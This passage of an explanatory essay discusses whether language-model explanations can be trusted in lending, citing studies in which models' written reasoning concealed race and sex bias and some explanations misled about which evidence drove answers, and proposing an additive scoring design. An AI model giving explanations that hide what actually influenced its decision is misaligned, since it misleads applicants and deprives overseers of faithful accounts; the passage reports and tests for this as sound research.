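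That remedy may not work in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the researchers added details such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part, so someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the bias in either direction. Changing the name or the stated race and running the model again reveals it.

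*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general test. The researchers list the facts in a question, change them one at a time and measure how much each change affects the model's answer. They then check whether the model's explanations mention the facts that mattered most. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of that bias, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. A lender could run the same test on past applications before putting any model-written reason in a notice.

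*Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, who formerly led the OCC, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models. For credit, a safer design is to keep the language model out of the decision. The language model could extract facts such as monthly income and missed payments from bank statements, and an additive model could then score those facts.

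The applicant could see the recorded facts and correct them, and the lender could read the reasons for its decision from the curves. The language model might still misread a document, but an applicant can spot a wrong income figure much more easily than a flaw in the reasoning behind a refusal. The lender would give up whatever else the language model could have inferred from the documents, but it can measure that loss by comparing both designs on past loans before choosing one.
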